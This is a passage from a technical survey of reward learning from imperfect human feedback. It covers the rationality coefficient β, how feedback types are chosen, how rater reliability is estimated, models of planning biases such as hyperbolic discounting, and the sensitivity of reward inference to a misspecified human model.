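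They advise erring on the low side if a good estimate isn't available. This is sound for interpreting feedback that has already arrived, but their later experiments show that it is less safe for deciding what to ask next.

### What a fitted β does about a bias

Real people also have biases, and no value of β describes a bias exactly. Ghosal and colleagues gave their simulated people three, one at a time:

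- Short-sightedness: the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- Attention to extremes: the person judges a route largely by its most rewarding moment and not by its total.
- Optimism: the person overestimates the chance that a move will turn out well. Moves in the grid sometimes went astray, so this affected how people planned. The simulation also covered pessimism, the same error in reverse.

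The robot was given no information about these biases. As before, it fitted β on known rewards, then used that β to learn a new reward. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret when people were short-sighted or attended to extremes. When one simulated person had both of these biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the robot was given the exact biases. When people were optimistic, fitting β made no real difference, and regret rose as the bias got stronger.

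A fitted β determines how much weight the robot gives a person's behaviour, but it doesn't capture the direction of the person's bias. The weighting helps only if the β from the calibration tasks still describes the person when the reward changes, and if the true reward still explains their behaviour better than the alternatives do.

Optimism failed on the first count, because the best-fitting β varied a lot from one reward to another. This makes sense, since an optimist's errors depend on where the good and bad outcomes are. When the optimism was very strong, no combination of reward and β came close to describing the behaviour. Short-sighted people, by contrast, had nearly the same β under every reward.

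Even with a stable β and a close fit, a robot may be unable to infer what a person wants. When people were extremely short-sighted, the noisy-choice model described their behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the robot couldn't tell which reward was theirs.

The type of feedback matters too. Fitting β clearly helped with short-sighted comparisons but gave only a slight, non-significant improvement with short-sighted stops. A person who misjudges where a move will lead may plan a bad demonstration but have no trouble comparing two finished routes. If a system can find out which types of feedback a bias doesn't affect, it can ask for those.

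The asymmetry between high and low guesses of β also appeared with biased people. With short-sighted demonstrations, assuming β = 0.5 narrowed the gap between the uncalibrated robot and the calibrated one, and assuming β = 5 widened it. But a robot given the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β, which is the main reason to model biases explicitly.

### Choosing which type to ask for

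A robot that can choose its questions should ask the one whose answer it expects to learn most from. Ghosal and colleagues measure this by expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the reward now − expected uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty here means entropy, which is 1 bit when two rewards are equally likely and zero when the robot is sure. The robot doesn't know what the person will answer, so it calculates how uncertain it would be after each possible answer and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is.

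For the earlier choice between a penalty of 3 and a penalty of 1, asking the owner to compare the two routes provides 0.94 bits of information if the owner's β is 5, 0.16 bits if it is 1, and less than 0.01 bits if it is 0.2.

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when the person is reliable, although a demonstration is a choice from every possible route and a comparison is a choice between just two. At low values of β, comparisons are more informative, even if the person has the same β for both types of feedback.

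A simplified version of their toy example shows why. An owner cares about only one of four objects in a room and wants the robot either to dust it or to keep well clear of it, so there are eight possible rewards, all equally likely. The robot can take 100 routes. For each object, one route dusts it and one keeps well clear of it, and the other 92 routes do neither. The route that matches the owner's wish is worth 1 point, the opposite route for that object is worth −1, and all the others are worth 0. The robot can ask the owner for a demonstration or for a comparison of the two routes for an object it picks.

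| Owner's β | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 1.67 bits | 0.25 bits |

With β = 1, the owner demonstrates the right route less than 3% of the time and usually ends up on one of the 92 routes that reveal nothing. The comparison excludes those routes from the owner's options. With β = 5, the owner demonstrates the right route 60% of the time, which reveals both which object matters and what to do with it. A comparison gives at most a quarter of a bit on average here, because three times out of four it concerns an object that the owner doesn't care about.

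The assumed β affects learning twice, once when the robot chooses a question and again when it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested the two effects separately. In one simulation, people were excellent at comparisons (β = 10), average at stops (β = 1) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Using the right βs to choose questions mattered a great deal, because a robot that assumed 1 throughout underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. In another simulation, the robot assumed a β of 10 for everything, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, which was reasonable, but it gave them far too much weight, so the β it used for interpretation mattered more.

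These results count against any fixed order of feedback types, including the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

### Seven people and a slippery grid

The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. For each participant and reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted the participant's β on the other four rewards and then tried to infer the one left out, which gave 35 trials.

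The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and if the participant didn't press a key in time, the agent kept moving in the same direction. Comparisons had no time limit, and participants could see each route drawn out with a count of the time spent on each colour.

Fitting β improved on the default of 1 when the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02, meaning a difference at least this large would occur by chance 2% of the time if fitting had no effect). The improvement was clearest when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons itself (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no significant difference with comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to participants making few mistakes.

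The study is good evidence that a β of 1 can be badly wrong for real people. It doesn't show that people in general compare better than they demonstrate, because the interface was built to produce that result. It also doesn't show that each person needs their own β, because the only alternative tested was the default of 1. One β for demonstrations and another for comparisons, each shared by all seven participants, might have worked just as well. The calibration tasks also used the same kind of grid and controls as the task they were meant to help with, and took place in the same session, so it's still unknown whether a β measured in one setting holds in another, or a month later.

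Participants could also see the reward on the screen. Ghosal and colleagues describe calibration as having to "incept" a reward into somebody's head, and say this may be hard outside an experiment. A reward that assigns points to colours is easy to follow, but it would be much harder to get raters to judge essays as though they wanted something they don't.

### When mistakes are informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a system can ask several people and already knows the β of each, asking the most reliable one every time is often not the best choice.

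A person who never makes mistakes always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly better or far better. A less reliable person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how close the options are. A person with β = 1 picks the way round the rug 62% of the time if it is better by half a point, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3 points. For a person with β = 10, the figures are 99.3% and practically 100%, and it would take hundreds of questions to tell the two cases apart.

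Barnett and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing whom to ask. Before each question, the system calculates the expected error in its reward estimate after an answer from each person, and asks the person who would make that error smallest. They tested the rule on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 people whose βs ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the system learned the reward more accurately with this rule than by asking the most reliable person every time, asking people at random, or always asking someone with β = 1. It began with the most reliable people, to learn which features were good and which were bad, and moved to less reliable ones to learn how good or bad each feature was.

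The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system already knows everyone's β. Otherwise, a high rate of mistakes could mean either that the options are close in value or that the person is careless. The second is that the questions are random pairs. A system that writes its own questions can learn the size of a preference from a reliable person too, by asking whether avoiding the rug is worth two extra moves, then four, then six. Barnett and colleagues left out question selection to isolate the effect of choosing whom to ask, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the system also chose its questions.

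### What an answer costs

A demonstration can take minutes and a comparison seconds, and some people won't give certain types of feedback at all. Neither of the methods above accounts for these differences, but the selection rule in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) does.

The robot already knows its task but not which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. It can request feedback in several formats, including approval of single actions, corrections, rankings and demonstrations. It groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where its predictions have been most wrong. It then chooses a format. A format scores higher if the person is likely to respond and if responding takes little effort, and lower if the robot's predictions still don't match the feedback after it has learned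 from it. A bonus for rarely tried formats keeps the robot from settling on one too early.

In four simulated settings, this approach caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included Ghosal and colleagues' method of choosing formats by information gain with fitted βs. Some of that safety came from doing the task less well. In a navigation test where the robot couldn't avoid all side effects, its routes had an average cost of 49, compared with 40 for the method with fitted βs.

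The comparison isn't a fair test of whether β is worth measuring, though, because Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is accurate whenever it arrives. They simulated it by choosing only among safe actions, so a model of human error could add little. Their system also must be told in advance how burdensome each format is and how likely the person is to respond. A complete rule would divide the information expected from an answer, given the person's β for that type of feedback, by the burden of answering. Ghosal and colleagues list cognitive burden and time as future work, so the two approaches could be combined.

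### Estimating β without a calibration task

Calibration tasks take time, and for many questions nobody knows the right answer. If several raters judge the same items, a system can instead estimate their reliability from how much they agree. Giving each rater their own rationality coefficient is now a common way to model differences between raters, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field.

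Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the rewards and each rater's β together, from comparisons alone. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It gives a higher β to raters whose choices agree with its current estimate of the rewards, then estimates the rewards again, relying more on raters with a high β. If a rater's β is negative, the algorithm treats each of their choices as evidence for the option they rejected.

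The scale of the rewards is still ambiguous, so Shejole and colleagues fix it by convention, shifting the rewards to average zero, rescaling them to a standard size and adjusting the βs to match. The resulting βs measure how reliable raters are relative to one another. The sign is also ambiguous, and fixing it requires assuming that most raters are trying to answer correctly.

One test used about 250,000 judgements, made by 4,091 raters, of which of two people in photographs was older. The true ages were known, and the method put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model, which treats all raters alike. On a smaller set of judgements about how hard passages were to read, the method got 69.59% right and Bradley–Terry got 68.04%, while an older method that also estimates reliability got 70.02%.

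These gains are small. In the photograph data, this is because the people who collected it had already removed bad raters using test questions with obvious answers. Shejole and colleagues added raters who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. When these made up as much as 44% of the total, the plain model did much worse, but the methods that estimate reliability still performed well. Estimating β from agreement seems to help most when nobody has screened the raters.

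Another difficulty is that many raters answer only a few questions. One remedy, called shrinkage, is to pull each rater's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when there is less data. If raters' βs average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the owner who got 15 out of 20 right would get a β of about 1.6 instead of 1.1. *PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to the way each rater uses a rating scale. It warns that fitting one model to everybody's ratings mixes up differences in scale use with differences in reward.

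Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead predict β from facts about the rater or the situation. The researcher fixes one part of the formula for β in advance, and the algorithm learns the other. The fixed part sets the scale, and without it one couldn't separate β from the reward using the data. They proved that the estimates converge on the true values as data accumulates, provided that the algorithm starts close enough to them and the model's other conditions hold. They also derived confidence intervals for the learned reward. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95% to 96% of the time.

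A system can use such intervals to choose cautiously among several answers. It can pick the one with the highest lower bound on its reward, and so avoid an answer that looks good only because the estimate is uncertain.

This approach can estimate β for someone who has never answered a question, but it gives the same β to everyone who shares the listed characteristics. It also assumes that all raters want the same thing. If the characteristics include age, and older raters have different tastes from the majority, the model may underestimate their rationality and give their answers less weight.

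### A separate β for each answer

A person's reliability may also vary from one question to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

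β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β has dropped to one half and k sets how sharply it drops. A choice that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

They trained models on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. For every label that favoured the correct answer, three favoured the biased one. On the larger of two datasets, models trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Models trained with a separate β for each comparison were correct 67.6% of the time. The original model, before this training, scored 42.4%.

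The formula shows why every fixed β fails. If three labels favour one answer and one favours the other, the reward model scores the majority's answer higher whatever β the labels share, and changing that β changes only the margin. The model scores the minority's answer higher only if that label's β is more than three times the β of each other label.

The method therefore depends on the language model's ability to detect the bias. Of the 29 types of bias in that dataset, the model detected 21 with more than 85% accuracy, and on all of those the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. On the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, which is close to guessing, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also had to calibrate the detector, using 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the cases where its outputs were consistently backwards and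 then reversing those outputs.

These experiments used simulated raters, and each question had an answer that the researchers could call correct. On a question of taste, using the detector would mean choosing which of a person's preferences to ignore. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism and defend the method only for errors that psychologists have documented over many years.

### When the raters are language models

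Developers now use language models as raters, and these differ in reliability too. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate each model's reliability from comparisons alone, with a method called BT-σ. Each model gives a probability that one text is better than another. The researchers ask about every pair in both orders and average the results, which removes any preference for whichever text comes first. They then fit the Bradley–Terry formula, dividing the quality gaps between texts by a number σ for each model, so σ corresponds to 1/β.

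A rater's σ is informative only when compared with other raters' σs. Qian and colleagues used models as raters and checked their σs against a separate sign of unreliability, which was how often each model gave circular preferences (A over B, B over C, then C over A). Models with more circular preferences tended to have a larger σ. Using the σs to weight the models' verdicts also gave better rankings than averaging the verdicts equally.

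All the methods that rely on agreement can give high reliability scores to raters who share a bias, and this problem is likely to be worse when the raters are language models. If two of three raters always choose the longer text and the third chooses the better one, the third is outvoted whenever the shorter text is better. The algorithm then gives the third rater a low β and the two biased raters high ones, because they agree with each other. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which uses a similar method, leaves shared biases to future work and assumes that raters' errors are independent given the quality of the items and each rater's reliability. Language models trained on similar data may well violate that assumption. A few questions with known answers would expose a shared bias, however much the raters agree.

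## Modelling regular mistakes in planning

A robot with a fitted β can give less weight to an unreliable demonstration, but it can't work out the direction of the error without a model of the person's regular mistakes. The most developed of these models cover planning mistakes, where a person knows what they want but misjudges how to get it.

### Writing a bias into the value calculation

A perfect planner compares actions by the reward they lead to, now and later. The value V(s) of a state s is the most reward a person can expect from there on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

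V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represent each bias as a change to one part of this equation. Noisy choice, for example, replaces the maximum with a rule that makes better actions more likely. The biases in the table below affect how a person treats time and chance. The hyperbolic formula comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015).

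| Bias | What the person does differently |
|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Uses too small a γ, or ignores everything more than h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + k·d) |
| Over- or underconfidence | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales them to sum to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the value of that outcome), then rescales |
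| False beliefs | Uses the wrong P, or is wrong about the current state |

Suppose a move succeeds 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An overconfident person with n = 2 plans as if it succeeded 97% of the time, and an underconfident person with n = 0.5 as if it succeeded 59% of the time.

The rug's owner can end up crossing the rug because they plan too few moves ahead. If they look only four moves ahead, they see that the straight route reaches the goal and is worth 3 points. The way round takes six moves, so they see the points it loses but not the reward at the end. A robot that assumes noisy choice would treat the owner's crossing as evidence that the rug hardly matters. If the robot knew how far ahead the owner looks, it would conclude only that the penalty for crossing is below 6 points, because with a higher penalty the owner would stay put.

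### Two walks past a donut shop

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this reversal, but a constant γ can't, because it shrinks a reward by the same fraction for each extra day. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 today, well below $100. A month away, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110.

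Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who discount this way. Naive planners assume they will weigh the options later as they do now, while sophisticated planners foresee that they will weigh them differently.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, has Alice choosing where to eat. A meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 24 points to her and a donut 10, and walking costs nothing. A donut shop is four moves from her starting point, and the cafe is eight. After four moves, the road to the cafe passes a fork with another branch of the donut shop one move away. With k = 1, the options look like this to her:

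| | Nearest donut shop | Donut shop by the fork | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10/5 = 2.0 | 10/6 = 1.7 | 24/9 = 2.7 |
| From the fork | – | 10/2 = 5.0 | 24/5 = 4.8 |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the cafe but gives in to the donuts at the fork. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, so she foresees that she would give in too and takes a ten-move road that avoids the fork. The cafe is worth 24/11, or about 2.2, to her by that road, which is still more than the nearest donut is worth.

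Suppose a robot watches Alice's walk and assumes β = 10. It assigns equal probability to her valuing the cafe at 24 and donuts at 10, and to the reverse.

Under the noisy-choice model, someone who prefers donuts has no reason to favour either branch, so the walk has a probability of about one half. Someone who prefers the cafe would have to give up 14 points at the fork, so for them the walk has a probability of almost zero. The robot therefore becomes almost certain that Alice prefers donuts. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces its confidence to about 70%, but no positive β reverses the conclusion.

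If the robot models Alice as a naive hyperbolic discounter, it correctly infers, with over 99.9% confidence, that she prefers the cafe. Under this model, someone who prefers donuts would value the nearest branch at 24/5 = 4.8 and the one by the fork at 24/6 = 4.0, and would walk past the nearest one only 0.03% of the time. Someone who prefers the cafe would have an 88% chance of behaving as Alice did.

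It also learns how much more she values the cafe than donuts. If donuts are worth 10 points, the cafe must be worth more than 18, or she would have gone to the nearest donut shop, and less than 25, or she would have resisted the donuts at the fork.

### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The robot in that example started with a correct model of Alice's bias, but Evans and colleagues' program has to infer the bias. It assigns a probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs, type of discounting, strength of discounting and noise, then updates these probabilities using the walk it observes. From a walk like Alice's, it infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive.

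False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. Beth's longer road passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may not have known it was closed, in which case perhaps she wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. The program keeps both possibilities open and weights each by how well it explains the walk.

In another test, a person ate donuts on two occasions out of three and took the long road to the cafe on the other. From this, the program inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A version that did not model time-inconsistent planning inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise.

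Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same behaviour. After seeing the walker choose the cafe twice, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation for Beth's. In the three-meal test, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to show much. These experiments test whether the program interprets behaviour as people do, but people could also misinterpret it.

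### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect planning

Behaviour is informative about the reward only if it would have been different under a different reward. A far-sighted owner goes round the rug whether the penalty is 3 points or 9, so a robot can't tell from the route which penalty applies. An owner who looks only four moves ahead drives over the rug if the penalty is 3 and stays put if it is 9. A robot that knows about this short-sightedness can tell the two penalties apart, so it learns more from this owner than from the far-sighted one.

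Chan and colleagues found this effect in small random environments with 64 possible rewards, where the robot always had the correct model of a simulated person. They tested eight departures from perfect planning at various strengths. For every departure except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. At many other strengths, it learned less.

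They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that gave different weights to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true reward |
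|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the true reward), so lower is better. With four candidates, guessing at random gives the true reward a probability of 25%. The robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver, but it learned enough from the most short-sighted one to effectively narrow the four rewards to two.

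Chan and colleagues proved that the difference is as large as possible in some environments, where a rational person behaves identically under every reward but a noisy person's choice probabilities differ under each one. This is also why Barnett and colleagues' less reliable raters were useful. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that, for yes-or-no decisions, it is easier to learn how a person trades off two kinds of error when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

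Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even be trained to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations. This would help only if the robot had an accurate model of the short-sightedness.

### Learning the bias from data

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a person's way of planning from demonstrations, without relying on a list of known biases. Any behaviour fits any reward if the planner can be anything, so they needed further assumptions, and they built two algorithms that make different ones. Both represent the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network that approximates the Bellman calculation. The network predicts behaviour from a reward, so the algorithms can adjust the reward until the prediction matches the observed behaviour.

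- With known rewards: the algorithm trains the network on 7,000 demonstrations whose rewards it knows. It then keeps the network fixed and infers the rewards behind another 1,000.
- Without known rewards: the algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 demonstrations.

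The demonstrations took place on random 14×14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, each with and without random noise. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the available true reward the resulting plan earned. The table shows the average scores separately for demonstrators with and without noise.

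| Method | Without noise | With noise | All demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

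Learning the planner did best overall, but only partly because it captured biases. For demonstrators without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a biased demonstrator who still ends up at the best square shows the robot where that square is. The clearest gain was with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the learned planner earned about 99% when given known rewards. Without them it earned about 76%, roughly the same as when the network assumed noisy choice.

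Approximating planning with a network lowered performance by about 11 percentage points, even when there was no bias to learn. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%.

The assumption of near-optimality was also essential. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on an optimal planner, the algorithm without known rewards earned 2.6%. They concluded that learning biases this way would require better neural planners, and that a middle ground between assuming a bias and learning everything was more promising for now.

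### What a wrong model costs

A robot that has to assume a bias may assume the wrong one. When Chan and colleagues' robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its beliefs about the reward could end up less accurate than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A roughly correct model of the bias often did much better. Assuming the right bias at the wrong strength, or confusing a small γ with a short horizon, usually still beat assuming noisy choice.

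*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of the person can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. In the paper's example, a person picks a setting between 0 and 1, and the unknown θ determines whether they want a low or a high one. The robot assumes noisy choice, which is right except that a person with θ near 0 wildly overvalues a tiny range of settings next to 1. Narrowing that range can bring the robot's model arbitrarily close to the truth, but if this person picks a setting inside the range, the robot wrongly infers that θ is near 1.

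Hong and colleagues proved that, if actions are continuous, someone could construct such a bias for any set of recorded actions. They consider such a bias unlikely in practice because it would have to occur at exactly the actions the robot happened to record.

They also found a condition that rules this out. Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. Let D be the average divergence between the person's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts for θ*. If the model is strongly log-concave in θ, with constant c, then

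expected squared distance between θ̂ and θ* ≤ (2/c) × D.

With unlimited data, fitting the model selects the θ̂ with the smallest divergence from the person's behaviour. Under strong log-concavity, the divergence grows by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̂. Since the divergence at θ* is only D, the squared distance between θ* and θ̂ is at most 2D/c.

The condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Ordinary tasks can violate it. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 grid where moving up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

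The bound can also be loose. If the person has false beliefs about the effects of actions, D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (largest error in the believed probabilities).

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the formula multiplies the model's error by 75,000. It guarantees that the reward error vanishes as the model improves, but does not guarantee that it is small for any realistic model. In simulations of grid worlds and a lunar landing game, however, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

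Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about inferring rewards from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out which errors each model of the person can have and still yield an acceptable reward, given unlimited data. They counted a reward as acceptable only if it had exactly the same best policies as the true one.

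- A model that assumes optimality tolerates no mistakes at all.
- The noisy-choice model tolerates any behaviour in which the person takes the best actions most often in every state and every other action at least occasionally. A wrong β does no harm here, although it does when a robot has little data or combines several feedback types.
- Neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions do.

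The discount factor matters because different rewards can produce identical behaviour. If we assign a number Φ(s) to every state s and add γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, the discounted additions along any trajectory sum to a constant set by the starting state. A person who plans with that γ therefore behaves as before.

If two people plan with γ = 0.98 and their rewards differ only by such a term, the robot infers the same reward for both. But if the robot uses γ = 0.99, the additions no longer cancel, leaving a difference of 0.01 × Φ(s′) between the two people's rewards at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, that is 10 points each time the robot enters it. The inferred reward can't be right for both people, and since Φ can be any size, the error has no limit.

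Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the all-or-nothing requirement with a measure of how far apart two rewards are, but still found that a very mild mistake in the model can cause a very large error in the reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error, because it places a reward far from its double, even though both lead to the same decisions, and can place two rewards very close together when they rank all policies in opposite orders.

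Much of the disagreement comes from how much is known about the reward beforehand. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the robot inferred a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. This rules out an arbitrary Φ. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, though they note that some of their negative results may not hold for a restricted set. A designer with only a rough model of the person is therefore safer using a reward with few unknowns.

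### Are simulated biases like human ones?

Nearly all the demonstrators so far were simulated. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) object that researchers' models of people are too simple and that even the more elaborate ones aren't based on evidence. For example, the benchmark B-Pref simulates raters who make mistakes or forget what they saw earlier, but it uses neither human data nor psychologists' findings about biases. Lindner and El-Assady argue that models should differ between people, depend on the context and change over time. The planning models above can differ between people, but they usually keep the bias fixed over time.

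Chan and colleagues defend simulation on the grounds that researchers can't choose a volunteer's biases or look up what the volunteer really wants. Asking the volunteer wouldn't reliably reveal this, because the answers may be biased too.

Giving people a goal avoids part of this problem. Hong and colleagues had ten people play the lunar landing game, in which the reward to infer was the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of models that blended near-optimal play with this policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurately the robot inferred the pad's position, with no sudden failures. This is evidence that the worst case is rare with human mistakes. But the models were improved by mixing in more of the policy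 whose behaviour they were meant to predict, and a designer normally doesn't have that policy. Pooling the players also hid any differences between them.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models biases that depend on the situation, using drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. A driver tends to notice an object if this improves the plan by more than the effort of keeping the object in mind, but habit can also affect what the driver notices. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drives over one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a strong habit crosses both and may slide into parked cars.

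Here the reward is known and the method infers the bias, as in a calibration task. In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, it estimated a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers notice parked cars whatever their habits, so the habit of ignoring them rarely affects how people drive. The most dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to find in ordinary driving. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real road scenes recorded by Waymo, but the drivers were still simulated.

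In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used data from 52 people who played a road-crossing game and 47 who played a highway-overtaking game. Their method learns one reward and several policies that plan different distances ahead, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first game and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method with unlimited foresight. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work on Google Maps, in which a model that planned ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with unlimited foresight.

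These results support the view that people's foresight is limited and varies, but they are much weaker evidence that the method learns what people want. Plain imitation, which learns no reward, predicted even more actions correctly (68.9% and 79.4%). The new method's rewards also differed from the standard method's only slightly more than they differed between two of its own training runs. The correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75 in the first game and 0.86 in the second, compared with about 0.80 and 0.87 between the two runs.

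Evans and colleagues had warned that good prediction isn't enough, and gave the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette that person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

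## Learning a separate correction for each person

A system can correct a person's errors without a theory of why they occur. It can compare the person's answers on calibration tasks with the known correct answers, learn how they differ, and remove the same difference from the person's later feedback.

Suppose the rug's owner corrects the robot's course with a steering dial. On practice tasks, the owner turns the dial 30 degrees when the right turn is 20 degrees, and 60 degrees when it is 40. The owner apparently turns the dial 1.5 times as far as necessary, so when the owner turns it 45 degrees beside the rug, the system can record a turn of 30. A β fitted on the same tasks would only reduce the weight of the owner's corrections.

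This works only if the owner makes the same error beside the rug as in the practice room. The feedback must also contain some information about what the owner meant. If the owner always turned the dial as far as it would go, the system could recover which direction the owner meant but not how far.

### Teachers who oversteer or react late

*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti et al., 2022) applied this idea to people teaching a simulated car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. There are two standard ways to teach such a car. In behavioural cloning, the person drives and the car learns to copy them. The car sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake, so a small error can take it somewhere the person never went. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the car drives and the person turns a steering wheel to show what it should do instead. After each attempt, the system adds these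 corrections to its data and retrains the car.

DAgger does well when the corrections are good, but people find it hard to give good ones. Some turn the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some turn it too early or too late. MIND MELD keeps DAgger's procedure and adjusts the corrections before the car learns from them:

1. The researchers prepared 16 recorded drives, some successful and some not, and used the first four for practice. For the others, a path planner and a controller calculated the best steering angle, o, at every moment.
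2. A group of 76 people watched the drives and turned the wheel as they thought the car should. This gave the system each person's angle, a, alongside the best one.
3. A neural network learned to predict the gap d = o − a. Its inputs were the person's steering shortly before and after each moment, and a list of numbers, w, describing that person's style. This list is called a personal embedding.
4. Each new person steers through the same drives. The system freezes the network, starts from the average w of the first 76 people, and adjusts only w until the predicted gaps fit.
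5. On a new course, where nobody has calculated the best angles, the system adds the predicted gap to the person's steering and trains the car on the result.

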